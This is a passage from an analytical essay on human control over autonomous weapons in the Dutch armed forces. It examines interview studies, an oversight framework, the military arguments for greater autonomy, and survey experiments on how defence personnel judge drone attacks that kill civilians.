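The philosopher Umbrello goes further than Ekelhof. In Schipper's summary, Umbrello argues that even a fully autonomous weapon can remain under meaningful human control if its design and the mission planning are both good enough. But he concedes that his approach suits planned missions, such as air operations, better than fast-changing fights on the ground, which makes it less useful to an army.

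### How specialists describe control

This view would be easier to assess if specialists agreed on what control consists of. In a study published in 2025, researchers from TNO and two Australian institutions examined whether they do. Between March and May 2024, they interviewed twelve people from the Netherlands and Australia, each with more than ten years of relevant experience. Four worked in human factors, four in engineering and AI, three in philosophy, and only one in the military, so the study provides very little evidence about what soldiers think.

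The researchers used the repertory grid technique, which psychologists developed to find out how people see a subject without suggesting answers to them. Each participant considered eight systems, including an ordinary car, a remotely piloted Reaper drone, a loitering munition that seeks out radars, and a small drone that hunts a person by face recognition. The interviewer presented three systems at a time and asked which two were alike in terms of control and how they differed from the third. Each answer supplied the two ends of a scale, such as continuous control and control exercised beforehand. The participant later rated all eight systems on each scale from 1 to 5.

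The twelve participants produced 156 scales. The researchers grouped 111 of them under 17 shared headings, and another 26 were unique to one person. No heading came up in all twelve interviews. The average overlap between any two participants' lists was about 0.18, where 0 means nothing in common and 1 means identical lists.

The method makes the disagreement look more severe than it is, because participants chose their own words and the researchers had to decide by hand which scales meant the same thing. The researchers also knew of no other repertory grid study that had used this measure, so they couldn't tell whether 0.18 was unusually low.

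The timing of control was among the most frequent headings, alongside autonomy and destructiveness. These specialists often treated control before launch as one end of a scale rather than as a lack of control. They disagreed about its moral implications. The face-recognition drone and the radar-seeking munition both fly without further human control after launch, but some participants thought the drone highly immoral because it would be unreliable, while others saw no fundamental difference between the two. Participants also said they often needed more context, such as how the algorithm had been tested and the precise conditions of use, which a commander who sets limits in advance also needs to know.

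### The Comprehensive Human Oversight Framework

Verdiesen's Comprehensive Human Oversight Framework is a way to check whether this control exists. It divides oversight into three layers: the technical layer is the weapon and its software, the socio-technical layer is the people who work with it, and the governance layer is the institutions and rules around them. Each layer has tasks before, during and after use, which makes a grid of nine cells. The Royal Netherlands Army supported the research, and Verdiesen thanks it for allowing independent work.

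| Layer | Before use | During use | After use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | Institutions set the mandate and rules of engagement and carry out the legal review | An independent body monitors the weapon's actions | Investigators establish what happened and who was responsible |
| Socio-technical | Commanders and operators train to work within the rules | People set goals and supervise, but the weapon chooses its actions | The armed forces revise training, doctrine and procedures |
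| Technical | Engineers turn legal rules into testable requirements and thresholds | The weapon checks its behaviour against its goals and limits | Logs and data show investigators what the system did |

Schipper compared the framework with what the interviewees said about the Dutch army and found two gaps during use. Once an autonomous weapon is active, people have no continuing control over it, and no independent body can monitor it in real time. Verdiesen's earlier work had already pointed to weaknesses there. Schipper also found a technical gap before use, because engineers can't yet show that a threshold on a recognition score amounts to compliance with the law.

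This third gap is the most serious for control in advance. A supporter can accept that the middle column has little in it, since the commander is meant to do the work beforehand. But then nearly all the control has to come from the left column, and Schipper found it weak at the point where the commander's instructions are turned into something a machine can follow.

The framework helps to find such gaps but doesn't close them, and Schipper concludes that it works as a diagnostic tool. It can show an army that it lacks real-time oversight of a drone beyond radio range, but not how to get that oversight. The framework also hasn't yet been tested on a weapon in service.

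Schipper tried to fill some of the gaps with a second method, called Glassbox, which checks the software's inputs and outputs without examining its inner workings. It works for rules that observers can verify, such as staying out of a forbidden area, waiting long enough between attacks or breaking off when the drone's confidence drops. Observers can't verify this way that the drone will recognise only lawful targets, because that depends on how reliably the software classifies what it sees.

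The commander's limits vary in reliability. A clock can enforce the time limit. The area limit is almost as simple, provided the drone can determine its position, though interviewees said that navigating without GPS is extremely difficult for ground vehicles. The target limit is the weakest because it depends on the drone recognizing targets correctly. A careful commander would rely mainly on area and time, and would pick a place where a recognition error is unlikely to kill anyone the law protects. That works at sea and perhaps on parts of an emptied front line, but not in most towns.

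### When the limits no longer fit

To control a weapon by setting limits in advance, a commander must be able to foresee roughly what it will do, and enemies will try to prevent that. One interviewee pointed out that once opponents learn a system can only detect tanks, they will stop sending tanks. The commander also needs to understand the software well enough to know when its test results no longer apply. Another interviewee said that very few people understand both military operations and programming.

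A commander who can't foresee how the weapon will behave can still refuse to launch it. A commander who launches it anyway is gambling, and a court might hold that person responsible for the result. But people can be responsible for a gamble without controlling how it turns out, so clear responsibility doesn't show that the limits gave the commander control.

The situation can also change after launch, and a drone that may search for an hour leaves more time for this than an artillery shell, which lands within a minute or two. The commander can make surprises less likely by shrinking the search area and shortening the search time, but this also makes the drone less likely to find a target. The commander can plan for some changes, for example by instructing the drone to break off if it detects a vehicle marked with a red cross. A rule for recognising a tank crew climbing out with their hands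 up is harder to write, and the commander has to think of that situation in advance.

The rule to hold fire in doubt is meant to cover whatever the commander failed to foresee, but it works only if the system can detect its own uncertainty. One interviewee observed that people asked to identify a vehicle say that it is an enemy or that they don't know, whereas a neural network produces a number, and research is still needed to establish what that number means. A network trained on ten types of vehicle may give an eleventh a high score as one of the ten. The system would then attack without referring the decision back to a person, because a high score does not trigger the rule.

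Even when the system does notice, it needs a working radio link to consult anyone. Without one, a drone that holds fire may have spared a civilian, but it has achieved no military purpose. An enemy who understands this can jam the link and disguise its tanks so that the drones keep finding things they can't identify. The commander's limits would still work as intended, but there would be strong pressure to lower the threshold.

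## The view that war against a capable enemy requires more autonomy

Some Dutch military personnel argue that their army will need weapons with more autonomy. They expect an army without them to be at a serious disadvantage against an enemy that jams radio links, attacks quickly and uses autonomous weapons itself.

Most of the evidence again comes from Schipper's interviews in the spring of 2025. The people who argued for more autonomy mostly did not reject human control, and some of them may be the same people who doubted that a machine can judge an attack. One interviewee said the army was interested in autonomy because it wanted more combat power and more safety for its personnel. A military programmer said autonomy is necessary in electronic warfare, when the risk to soldiers is high, and when few people are available to do many tasks spread over a large area.

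### Jamming and speed

An operator who flies a drone by remote control watches its video and sends steering commands back by radio. An enemy can drown out these signals with stronger ones on the same frequencies, and hills or buildings can also block them. A technical officer told Schipper that remote control means sending 4K images through the air, which makes troops vulnerable, and that connections in operational areas are often poor.

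A drone that can navigate by itself can carry on when jamming cuts its radio link. This is a good argument for autonomy in flying but a weaker one for autonomy in choosing targets, since a reconnaissance drone could finish its route and bring its pictures home. Drones can also be controlled through a fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming can't affect. Both armies in Ukraine fly such drones, although the cable limits their range and can snag.

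Jammers can also block satellite navigation, so the drone needs another way to find its position. One officer expected the army to use autonomous aircraft before autonomous ground vehicles, because flying is much easier than driving.

The argument from speed, that fast and dispersed fighting is more than human decision-makers can handle, appears mostly in Schipper's own summary of why the army wants autonomy. It works well for the ship's gun, because the incoming missile determines how long the crew has to respond. It works less well for a drone that searches for vehicles for an hour, because the side using the drone chooses when to launch it, and a parked truck will often still be there after an operator has spent a minute looking at it.

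One respondent even saw speed as an argument against AI, because an AI system would be too rigid in high-intensity combat. If it failed, soldiers who had come to rely on it would be in danger, or would have to do all the work themselves without being trained for it.

Two Dutch defence specialists also don't conclude that fast combat requires less human control. Herwin Meerveld, an air force lieutenant colonel, coordinates the defence ministry's data science centre, and Roy Lindelauf, a professor at the Netherlands Defence Academy, leads it. In *Context is Everything*, Meerveld and Lindelauf (2025) accept that nobody can oversee every action of software that defends a computer network, so accountability has to rest on designing the software to act predictably and leave a trace. For high-intensity combat, though, they write that ethical and legal standards "demand full human control over weapon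 systems". They don't explain how a force could keep that control once the enemy has jammed its communication links.

### Few soldiers and large areas

A remotely piloted drone needs at least one operator for as long as it flies. An army with few soldiers and a long front would like one person to handle many drones, and the Dutch forces are working on this. *Onbemande drones steeds belangrijker*, a June 2026 report by the Dutch current-affairs programme EenVandaag, describes tests on the North Sea and in Den Helder in which staff steer unmanned systems from a central point, so that each system no longer needs its own operator. A specialist involved called the work experimental and said things sometimes don't go as planned.

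One person can handle several drones and still approve each attack. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that each drone flies and searches by itself, reports a possible target every ten minutes, and needs a minute of the operator's attention each time. Each drone then takes up a tenth of the operator's time. Five drones would keep one operator busy half the time, whereas flying them remotely would take five pilots. Ten would take up all of the operator's time, and because targets tend to appear in groups, requests would start to queue with well under ten.

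So a shortage of people justifies automating the flying and searching first. It justifies automating the attack only when there are far more drones than operators can keep up with, and the Netherlands may be heading that way. Under the defence white paper of June 2026, the Dutch forces plan to use unmanned systems wherever possible and aim to have them deliver more than half of their strikes within five years, according to Welingelichte Kringen's *Onbemande systemen worden de norm bij de Nederlandse krijgsmacht*. A person can still approve every attack by an unmanned weapon, but the more of these weapons an army buys, the harder it becomes to find enough people to do so.

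The safety of soldiers is mainly a reason to use unmanned weapons, whether or not they are autonomous. A robot that enters a trench in place of a soldier protects that soldier whether the robot or an operator picks the targets. In an August 2026 speech, *Toespraak staatssecretaris Boswijk bij International Catholic Legislators Network te Rome* (Boswijk, 2026), Derk Boswijk, a politician and the Dutch state secretary for defence, was impressed that Ukrainian troops had retaken a position that year with only ground robots and drones. He was attracted by the idea of keeping Dutch troops out of the trenches, but he also called it unacceptable to entrust life-or-death decisions to machines without proper human control.

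### Whether refusing autonomy would be unethical

Some interviewees made a moral argument as well as a military one. An expert told Schipper that if you don't adopt autonomy, "you also have an unethical situation", because "you'll be completely slaughtered". An officer said that the Netherlands would be at a significant disadvantage if it faced Russia and did nothing. Another interviewee pointed out that anyone can modify drones cheaply or build them at home.

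The Dutch chief of defence, General Onno Eichelsheim, made a similar case about China in a speech that Defensie (2022) summarised. He said that within fifteen years China would probably have weapons that can operate fully autonomously in all domains, and that "lagging behind is not an option in this race". He was talking about military AI in general, so the speech doesn't show that he wanted Dutch weapons to choose their own targets.

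The moral argument is based on a state's duty to the soldiers it sends into danger. If an enemy's autonomous weapons would kill many of them, and having such weapons too would prevent this, then refusing them also leads to deaths, and whoever refuses should have to justify that. This is a fair complaint about a debate in which only the use of autonomous weapons seems to need a moral defence. But by saying "also", the expert allows that using the weapons may be wrong too, in which case the army still has to compare two bad options.

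The comparison depends on which kind of autonomy would save the soldiers. A gun that automatically shoots down incoming drones protects them directly and mostly hits machines. A drone that hunts vehicles by itself protects them only by destroying the enemy first, and its mistakes can kill civilians, whom the expert's remark leaves out.

The fact that an enemy has a weapon also can't be enough to justify using the same kind, since that reasoning would justify chemical weapons against an enemy who used them. A supporter of autonomy can reasonably reply that chemical weapons are always illegal, while an autonomous weapon might be able to comply with the law. But then the army first has to know whether its weapon can tell lawful targets from unlawful ones, and the enemy's decision to use such weapons is no evidence that it can.

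One reply came from the respondent who thought the Netherlands would give up what it was fighting for if it fought as Russia does. The respondent drew on Clausewitz, the Prussian general who described war as a continuation of politics, to argue that how a country fights affects its political aims and that fully autonomous weapons may undermine those aims in the long run. The respondent admitted that obeying the law of war puts the Netherlands at a disadvantage against such an opponent. Meerveld and Lindelauf have a related worry that ethical lapses with AI could damage NATO's moral authority.

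This reply is a convincing argument against copying an enemy who ignores the law. It is a weaker argument against a Dutch commander using an autonomous weapon lawfully, because that commander isn't fighting as Russia does. The respondent seems to have seen this, since he or she wanted to weigh the political damage from using such weapons against the danger that the opponent forces the Netherlands to give up its aims anyway. Both sides think either choice does some harm, but they disagree about which harm is greater.

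### Last-mile autonomy

Last-mile autonomy, in which a strike drone flies the final stretch to its target by itself, appeals even to soldiers who want a person to choose every target. An interviewee pointed to its use in Ukraine, where its main purpose is to get past anti-drone defences, especially jamming.

In a typical version, the operator flies the drone by remote control and marks a vehicle on the video. The software stores the vehicle's appearance, finds it in each new frame, and steers the drone to keep it in view. If the link then fails, the drone continues to the vehicle and explodes. The link is most likely to fail at this stage, because the drone is flying low, far from its operator and close to the jammers that protect the target.

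Someone who thinks a person must judge each attack can accept most of this. A person has looked at this vehicle and decided to attack it, much as a soldier does before firing a guided missile that nobody can call back. Under the standard definition, the drone may not be an autonomous weapon, because it doesn't select its target.

The operator loses the chance to call off the attack. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone covers a mile in about a minute. In that time a bus could pull up beside the vehicle or the vehicle's crew could surrender, but either is much less likely in a minute than during an hour of searching.

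The legal policymaker who expected manufacturers to stretch the last mile to two miles and then three worried that nobody would know when to stop them. At the same speed, three miles takes about three minutes. Another of Schipper's interviewees said that until recently industry had told the military what it wanted, and "we adapt ourselves to the technology". If the military adapts in this way, the limit could move with each purchase without anyone in the ministry deciding to move it.

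### From following a target to finding one

What the software does when it can no longer detect the marked vehicle matters more than distance, which is probably the wrong thing to limit.

The simplest drone gives up if it loses sight of its target. A better one searches for the same vehicle to reappear, but might pick the wrong one if several look alike. A third version could switch to another vehicle of the same type if the first has gone, and a fourth could search the area for any vehicle of that type. An engineer might see each version as a modest improvement that makes the drone more useful under jamming, but from the third version on, the drone may attack a vehicle that no person has looked at. A ministry could allow the first two versions and forbid the others, which would be a clearer rule than a maximum number of miles.

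Longer distances make the later versions more tempting. A tank three miles away may be only a few pixels wide on a small drone's wide-angle camera. If the link fails at that distance, the operator will not yet have been able to mark the tank, so the drone can attack only if it recognises a target by itself.

The Ukrainian drone commander in Schipper's sample seems to have wanted something like this. He called such systems very important but complained that competing manufacturers don't all share their target libraries, the collections of examples from which software learns to recognise kinds of target. A drone that only follows a marked vehicle wouldn't need a target library.

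Technical difficulty won't keep armies from taking these steps. A technical specialist told Schipper that autonomous shooting "is not difficult" and that the objections to it are ethical. Shooting, the function many interviewees most want to keep from machines, may therefore be easier to automate than some functions they would gladly hand over, such as driving without GPS.

### Swarms, and autonomy only where it is needed

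The manpower argument applies most strongly to swarms, which are large groups of drones that coordinate with each other. A swarm could overwhelm an enemy's defences and keep working after losing some of its drones. A high-ranking officer told Schipper that the army was following the idea. But another respondent said in the spring of 2025 that the technology wasn't yet stable enough to deploy, and that it would already have appeared in Ukraine if it were.

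Meerveld and Lindelauf listed several unsolved problems with drone swarms in May 2025. Supervising a swarm puts too heavy a mental load on its operators, enemies can jam or fake the satellite signals it navigates by, and the drones have to combine noisy and incomplete observations into one picture. The Dutch tests of June 2026 concern the simpler task of steering many systems from one point, which doesn't require the systems to coordinate with each other.

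Even a working swarm wouldn't have to choose its own targets. One interviewee could imagine a neural network coordinating hundreds or thousands of ground vehicles to make the formation more efficient, while fixed rules still determined when each vehicle fired.

Others in the sample wanted autonomy only where the situation calls for it. Under this approach, a commander setting limits in advance first checks whether the situation calls for autonomy, and returns to closer control once the reason for it, such as heavy jamming, disappears. One of them added that even a highly autonomous system works better when it can share information with its commander.

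The argument for autonomy is harder to answer if the enemy jams a whole stretch of front and keeps its vehicles moving, because operators then can't mark targets in advance or approve attacks later. A drone that only follows a marked vehicle would be of little use, and military necessity would favour letting the drone choose its own targets. In *Human Oversight in AI-Driven Defence* (2025), Marcel Scherrenburg, who works at a Dutch civil-military command, calls the accuracy of a drone that recognises targets impressive, but asks whether anyone can rely on it for choices about human lives, which take judgement as well as precision. An army whose communications were jammed in a town would need such a drone as much as an army on a front line that civilians had left, but in the town the drone would be far more likely to kill the wrong people.

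## Whether soldiers judge the same attack more harshly when a machine decides

Schipper's interviewees explained why they wanted more or less autonomy, but not how much their reaction to an attack would depend on whether a machine carried it out. Two student theses, one Dutch and one Swedish, examine this by describing the same attack to defence personnel but varying the weapon. In both, people viewed more autonomous weapons more negatively. The Dutch respondents worried more about the autonomous drone and trusted it less, but they didn't rate its attack as significantly less fair.

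### One convoy, three drones

The Dutch experiment comes from Verdiesen's *Agency perception and moral values related to Autonomous Weapons* (2017), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology that predates her oversight framework. The Royal Netherlands Army posted her to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for five months to do the research, and the 2020 edition, published after the thesis won a military ethics prize, lists her as a major. She and two of her supervisors later published the moral ratings alongside a separate survey of civilians in *Moral Values Related to Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Verdiesen, Santoni De Sio and Dignum, 2019).

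Verdiesen used snowball sampling, emailing a link to about 40 military personnel, who passed it on to others. This brought in 327 responses, of which 239 were usable. The usable responses came from 149 soldiers and 90 civilian employees of the Dutch defence ministry. Of these 239 people, 227 were men.

Everyone read a short story about a convoy taking supplies to a camp near Mosul in Iraq. The commander has ordered an armed drone to protect the convoy. Three miles from the camp, the drone detects a vehicle approaching at high speed behind a mountain range. The four people inside have large weapon-shaped objects, and the drone identifies the driver as a known member of an insurgent group. The drone attacks and kills all four, as well as five children who were playing near the road.

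Each respondent read one of three versions of the story. In the first, the drone is "human operated", and in the second it is "autonomous". In the third, the autonomous drone also "independently deliberates" over several courses of action, compares their advantages and drawbacks, and then chooses to attack. Survey software assigned the versions at random, so any difference in the answers between versions should come from the wording.

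Respondents then rated nine statements about the drone on a scale from 0 (strongly disagree) to 100 (strongly agree). The table gives the mean scores for four of them.

| Statement about the drone | Human-operated | Autonomous | Autonomous and deliberating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its actions respect human dignity | 36 | 28 | 24 |
| It can be trusted to act correctly in future | 41 | 30 | 30 |
| Its actions worry me | 53 | 67 | 72 |
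| It is to blame for the action | 23 | 15 | 18 |

Verdiesen tested most of the differences for statistical significance. A difference counts as significant if one at least that large would occur less than one time in twenty when the type of weapon had no effect. The human-operated drone scored significantly higher on dignity and trust, and significantly lower on worry. It also did better on support for military use of such drones and on confidence that the drone would act correctly in future, although the confidence result adds little because that statement is nearly the same as the trust statement.

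Verdiesen compared three pairs of versions on seven ratings. About one of these 21 comparisons could reach significance by chance, but chance is unlikely to explain why the human-operated drone was rated more favourably on five of the seven ratings, even though the ratings overlap.

The gaps are moderate. Respondents also rated the human-operated drone below the midpoint on trust and dignity.

### What the word "autonomous" suggested

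Telling people that the drone deliberates made little difference, and none of the seven ratings differed significantly between the two autonomous versions. This may be because respondents already imagined a machine with a mind of its own when they read "autonomous".

Verdiesen's main hypothesis was that military personnel would see an autonomous weapon as a tool like any other, with no mental states. To test it, she asked how far the drone thinks, sets goals, acts freely and achieves its goals, and combined the answers into a single score for what she calls agency. If the hypothesis were right, the plain autonomous drone should have scored about the same as the human-operated one.

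It scored clearly higher (p = 0.001; chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in a thousand). Adding the sentence about deliberation raised the score only slightly more, and that difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.063). Verdiesen rejected her hypothesis.

Agency is also the only measure for which Verdiesen reports soldiers and civilian staff separately. The two groups gave similar scores to the human-operated drone and the plain autonomous one, but soldiers attributed much more agency to the deliberating drone than civilians did. Verdiesen wondered whether soldiers had taken the description literally while civilians interpreted it more freely. She also noted that more of the civilians had worked with AI, and perhaps they were less impressed. She warned against concluding much from the difference.

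### Judging the attack and judging the weapon

Whether respondents judged the attack more harshly depends on which statements count as judgements of the attack. "The actions of the drone are fair" is clearly one, but "I support the use of these type of drones by the military" is about a kind of weapon, and the trust statement is about what the drone will do next.

Verdiesen found no significant difference between the versions in how fair respondents considered the drone's actions or in whether it had acted as they expected. The fairness result surprised her, because she had expected people to see the human-operated drone's actions as fairer. Verdiesen and colleagues describe the ratings for fairness, expectations and harm as equal. That is a little too strong, since a real difference could be too small to detect with 239 people, but any gap in fairness was probably modest.

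So the respondents mostly judged the weapon more harshly, not the attack. Even someone with no objection to autonomy could reasonably do this. If an operator makes a terrible decision, the next operator may make a better one, but if a drone's software makes it, every drone with that software may do the same in the same situation. Even though both attacks kill five children, the deaths give more reason to worry about the autonomous drone's future conduct than about the human-operated drone's.

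Verdiesen offers two other explanations for the lower trust. People may be more familiar with human-operated drones, or they may have more faith in human decisions than in machine decisions. Her data can't separate these explanations from each other or from the one about software, because a respondent who objects to any machine deciding and one who expects this machine to fail again would both move the slider towards zero.

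One respondent's comment contains both attitudes. The respondent thought a human should decide on each attack as long as no algorithm can estimate collateral damage well, which implies that a better algorithm could be allowed to decide. But the respondent also demanded that a commander in the field "always have the last call", which would apply however good the algorithm became.

Among the statements about the attack, the autonomous drone scored significantly worse only on dignity. Verdiesen thinks this contradicts the philosopher Asa Kasher, who argued that human dignity depends on the intentions and decisions of the person operating a weapon, not on the nature of the weapon. In her view, the intentions and decisions were the same in all versions, so respondents must have been reacting to the machine.

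Kasher could accept the result. The words "human operated" imply that a person with intentions controls the drone, while the autonomous versions mention only the commander who ordered it to protect the convoy. Respondents may have given the autonomous drone a lower score because nobody in the story had decided that these people should die. The survey also records perceptions, so it can't show whether a death caused by a machine really shows less respect for the dead. Verdiesen cautions that the lower dignity scores don't mean military personnel disapprove of autonomous weapons.

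### "The drone is to blame"

However, defence staff assigned more blame to the human-operated drone, giving it 23 points compared with 15 and 18 for the autonomous ones. Verdiesen and colleagues call this surprising but don't explain it.

The most likely problem is the wording of the statement, "The drone is to blame for the action". Verdiesen deliberately asked about the drone and not its operator so that she could compare the machines. But someone who has just read about a human-operated drone may take "the drone" to include the person flying it, as people do when they complain that a car cut them off. If so, the human-operated drone scored higher than the autonomous one because respondents were also blaming its operator, and the autonomous drone had no operator to blame.

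A respondent who took the question literally would instead answer close to zero for any of the drones, because a machine can't deserve blame. All three averages are low, which suggests that many respondents thought this way. One of Schipper's interviewees later said something similar, that he thought nobody could exact retribution on an autonomous system.

A third possibility is that respondents did blame somebody for the autonomous drone's attack, perhaps the commander who sent it or the company that made it, but had no way to say so in the survey. In a pilot study among online workers, Verdiesen had also asked about the commander. Those respondents blamed the commander significantly less when the mistake came from an autonomous weapon that could learn or that behaved unpredictably, and she suspected that they had shifted the blame to the drone. She dropped the question from the final study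 because she wasn't sure how to explain the result and thought the subject needed more research.

The differences in blame may also be due to chance. Verdiesen didn't report a significance test for them. Assuming individual answers had a standard deviation of 25 points, which is plausible for such a scale, a rough estimate puts the 8-point gap between the human-operated drone and the plain autonomous one right at the edge of significance, and the 5-point gap to the deliberating drone well short of it.

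I think the wording is the most likely explanation. Whatever the cause, the blame scores can't show that defence staff are more lenient when a machine kills civilians, because the staff were never asked whom they held responsible.

Respondents who saw more thought and free will in the drone were not noticeably more inclined to blame it. These agency scores correlated with seven of the nine ratings, but not with blame or harm. People can apparently think of a machine as making a decision without thinking it can be guilty.

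### The online civilians

In a separate survey, Verdiesen and colleagues gave the same three stories to 294 civilians on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. These respondents blamed the autonomous drones far more than the human-operated one, with mean scores of 49 and 50 against 29. They too were more worried about the autonomous drones (66 and 70 against 58) and less willing to support their use. They trusted the three drones almost equally, with scores between 40 and 43.

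According to the article, the two surveys cannot be compared directly. Their respondents differ in nationality and recruitment as well as profession, and the defence sample includes 90 civilians. The results therefore do not establish that soldiers have learned not to blame their tools while civilians haven't.

The article's summary overstates the agreement between the two samples. It says both groups perceive autonomous weapons as having less respect for the dignity of human life, but the online civilians gave the human-operated drone 29 for dignity and both autonomous drones 31, a very slight difference in the other direction. The results section correctly describes these scores as equal, and the conclusion says the effect was "less apparent" among civilians. Both samples did express worry about autonomous weapons and lower support for them.

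Campaigners often argue that killing by machine is an affront to human dignity. The article is evidence that one group of mostly male Dutch defence staff leaned towards that view in 2017, but a reader of the summary could mistake it for proof that soldiers and the public agree with the campaigners.

### Who answered

The Dutch scores cover both soldiers and civilian staff. Verdiesen analysed the two groups together because 149 soldiers, spread over three versions, were too few for a robust separate analysis. It is therefore unclear whether the soldiers contributed to the gaps.

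Soldiers probably account for at least part of the 11-point gap in trust between the human-operated drone and the autonomous ones. Civilians made up 38 per cent of the sample. If their share was similar in each version of the experiment and soldiers trusted all the drones equally, civilians would have had to trust the autonomous drones about 29 points less than the human-operated one to produce that gap. The two groups agreed closely about the autonomous drones' agency, so they probably didn't differ that much on trust. But the experiment can't show whether the soldiers' own gap was 4 points or 14.

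The survey used snowball sampling, so the people who forwarded or answered it may care more about autonomous weapons than their colleagues do. Verdiesen accepts that she can't generalise to the whole defence organisation. Any such bias should affect the average scores more than the gaps between versions, because interested people should have ended up in all three groups.

That defence holds only if the random assignment worked, and the groups were suspiciously uneven. The human-operated version had 64 usable responses and the plain autonomous one had 96, which leaves 79 for the deliberating one. If everyone had an equal chance of getting each version, a split at least this uneven would occur only about once in 25 times.

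Verdiesen suggests two possible causes for the uneven group sizes. The software may have been faulty, in which case the comparison is probably still sound. Or people who had expected a survey about autonomous weapons may have given up when they saw a story about an ordinary drone. If those who left were the ones most worried about drones of any kind, the remaining readers of the human-operated version would be calmer than the other two groups, and part of the gap in worry would reflect who stayed rather than what they read. Verdiesen discusses this problem in the thesis and had contacted the software company about it. The 2019 article gives the group sizes but doesn't list their unevenness among its limitations.

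### Children die in every version

Every respondent in the final experiment read about an attack that killed five children, which is an extreme case. The results therefore show how defence staff compare autonomous and human-operated drones after a disaster. The experiment didn't test whether they would also trust an autonomous drone less when it does its job lawfully, for example by stopping the vehicle and hurting nobody else.

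Verdiesen's pilot studies had included stories with good outcomes, but she kept only the one with a bad outcome because it showed the clearest differences between the weapons. That was reasonable with room for only three versions, but it means the differences in the final study may be larger than they would be for an average mission.

The second pilot gives some idea of what the missing versions might have shown. Its respondents had more trust and confidence in the weapon after a good outcome than after a bad one, and in every version they considered a good outcome much fairer. Yet overall they trusted the human operator more and worried about the human operator much less, so the preference for a human probably doesn't disappear when no innocent people die. But the respondents were online workers, not soldiers, and Verdiesen did not repeat the comparison with defence personnel.

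The story also doesn't mention whether the drone or its operator could see the children before the attack, which a military reader would want to know. If they could, the main question is whether an attack expected to kill five children was proportionate to the threat to the convoy, and if they couldn't, it is whether anyone took enough care to look. A respondent might assume that a human operator would have seen the children and a machine wouldn't, or the reverse, and those assumptions would affect the scores.

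Respondents also aren't told what control people had over the autonomous drone. The 2019 article adopts the Dutch advisory councils' definition, under which nobody can stop the attack once launched, but the story describes the drone only as "autonomous". A respondent could picture a supervisor able to abort the attack, a commander who has set tight limits on where the drone may attack, or nobody in control at all. Schipper's interviewees argued about these differences.

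The human-operated version is almost as vague. Verdiesen changed only the label, so the drone still detects the vehicle, identifies the driver and attacks. The text doesn't describe an operator, and readers who would have cared about an operator's judgement had to imagine it. Changing only the label keeps the experiment clean, but it means the experiment compares two labels more than two ways of making a decision.

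Finally, the answers are old. Verdiesen collected them before she defended the thesis in August 2017, more than four years before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine and about two years before the Dutch public learned of their country's part in the Hawija bombing. Her respondents were comparing a familiar technology with one they knew mostly from hearsay. The enemy in the story is a car full of insurgents who cannot jam a radio link, so the scenario hardly raises the argument for autonomy that Dutch officers now base on electronic warfare.

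### The Swedish cadets

*Autonomins baksida* ("The downside of autonomy"), a Swedish thesis, comes closer to varying human control by degrees. Its respondents, future Swedish officers with different professional backgrounds, considered two fictional attacks that were ethically problematic and affected civilians. One centred on the rule of distinction and the other on proportionality. The respondents judged how defensible each attack would be with various degrees of weapon autonomy.

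The cadets found the attack less ethically defensible the more autonomous the weapon was. The published summary doesn't give the size of the effect or the number of cadets, so the thesis is only weak support for the Dutch findings.

The cadets judged the attack itself more harshly as autonomy increased, whereas the Dutch respondents saw no clear difference in fairness. One explanation is that "ethically defensible" is a higher standard than "fair". A respondent could think it fair to attack a car full of armed insurgents and still find the method hard to defend.

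The study designs may also explain the difference. Each Dutch respondent saw a single drone, while the Swedish cadets considered several degrees of autonomy for the same attack, which made it obvious what the survey was about. Someone who believes in human control will then probably give a lower rating with each increase in autonomy, if only to be consistent. People who see a single version have no such prompt, so their answers are closer to a first reaction. Side-by-side comparisons measure a principle that officers may apply when writing rules, but they are a poorer guide to how officers would react to news of a real attack.

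Cadets may also give the answer they learned in class, because they have recently been taught the law of armed conflict and have little or no experience of command. Their views are still relevant because they will command units when such weapons are common.

### When nobody has died yet

The Dutch defence staff and the Swedish cadets judged only attacks that harmed civilians. A later online exercise fills a little of this gap. Fourteen experts on autonomous weapons, three of them military, considered a drone protecting soldiers who are clearing a road of explosives. The drone detects movement behind a rock and recognises weapons aimed at the soldiers. The experts ranked several actions the drone could take next, without knowing their outcomes.

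The group ranked the option in which the drone only warned the soldiers first, followed by the options in which it asked permission to attack and then those in which it attacked automatically. The statement that none of the options was acceptable ranked last. Twelve rankings were usable. After a discussion of the values at stake, the group's order stayed the same except that the two automatic options changed places.

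So people preferred human approval even though no civilians died in the scenario and soldiers could die while waiting for permission. But most of the group didn't reject automatic attack outright, or the last option would have ranked higher. Only three participants were military, and their rankings are mixed in with everyone else's, so the exercise can't show what soldiers prefer.

The discussion is more useful than the ranking. In some options, the drone used face recognition to identify the people behind the rock as enemies with 99 per cent confidence. A computer vision expert considered this too uncertain and no improvement. Military participants without that expertise took the figure as a sign that the system was more reliable. They also judged the scene by their rules of engagement and by whether the people behind the rock showed hostile intent. If soldiers tend to find a high confidence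 score reassuring, their trust in a weapon could depend on how its makers present the numbers. That would be a problem for any form of control that relies on soldiers' judgement.

### What a better experiment would vary

Together, the Dutch and Swedish theses make it fairly likely that European defence personnel think worse of an autonomous weapon than of a human-controlled one when civilians are among the victims. Neither thesis shows that they object to autonomy itself rather than to the errors they expect from it. Testing this would require asking them about an autonomous weapon that they don't expect to make those errors.

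An experimenter could test whether soldiers prefer human crews only because they consider them more reliable. Respondents would be told that, over thousands of missions, human crews and the autonomous drone had wrongly killed civilians equally often. If soldiers still preferred the human crew, reliability couldn't be the whole reason. In another version, the machine would have the better record. Soldiers who want a person to decide only because machines aren't good enough yet should then prefer the machine, while those who think a person must always decide should still prefer the human crew. This distinction was the hardest to draw from Schipper's interviews.

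The stories should also spell out the human role. In one, an operator looks at the vehicle and approves the attack. In another, an operator watches and has ten seconds to stop the attack. In a third, the commander has limited the drone to a stretch of road for half an hour and then lost contact. The word "autonomous" could be left out of all of them to prevent respondents from reacting to the label.

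Verdiesen proposed a larger study using a version of the Moral Machine, a website where, by May 2017, about three million people had judged dilemmas involving self-driving cars. Visitors would see two attacks that differ in one respect and choose the more acceptable one. She wanted to vary the weapon, the place (desert or village), who the bystanders are and how many, whether they die, and whether the drone is defending a convoy or attacking vehicles on a target list.

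Her plan would add the lawful, successful attacks that were missing. Its last variable is also useful, because soldiers might accept an autonomous drone that protects them but not one that hunts for targets. But the weapon would still be either human-operated or autonomous, with nothing in between, and participants would get no information about its record. A forced choice also shows only which of two attacks people prefer, even if they consider both unacceptable.

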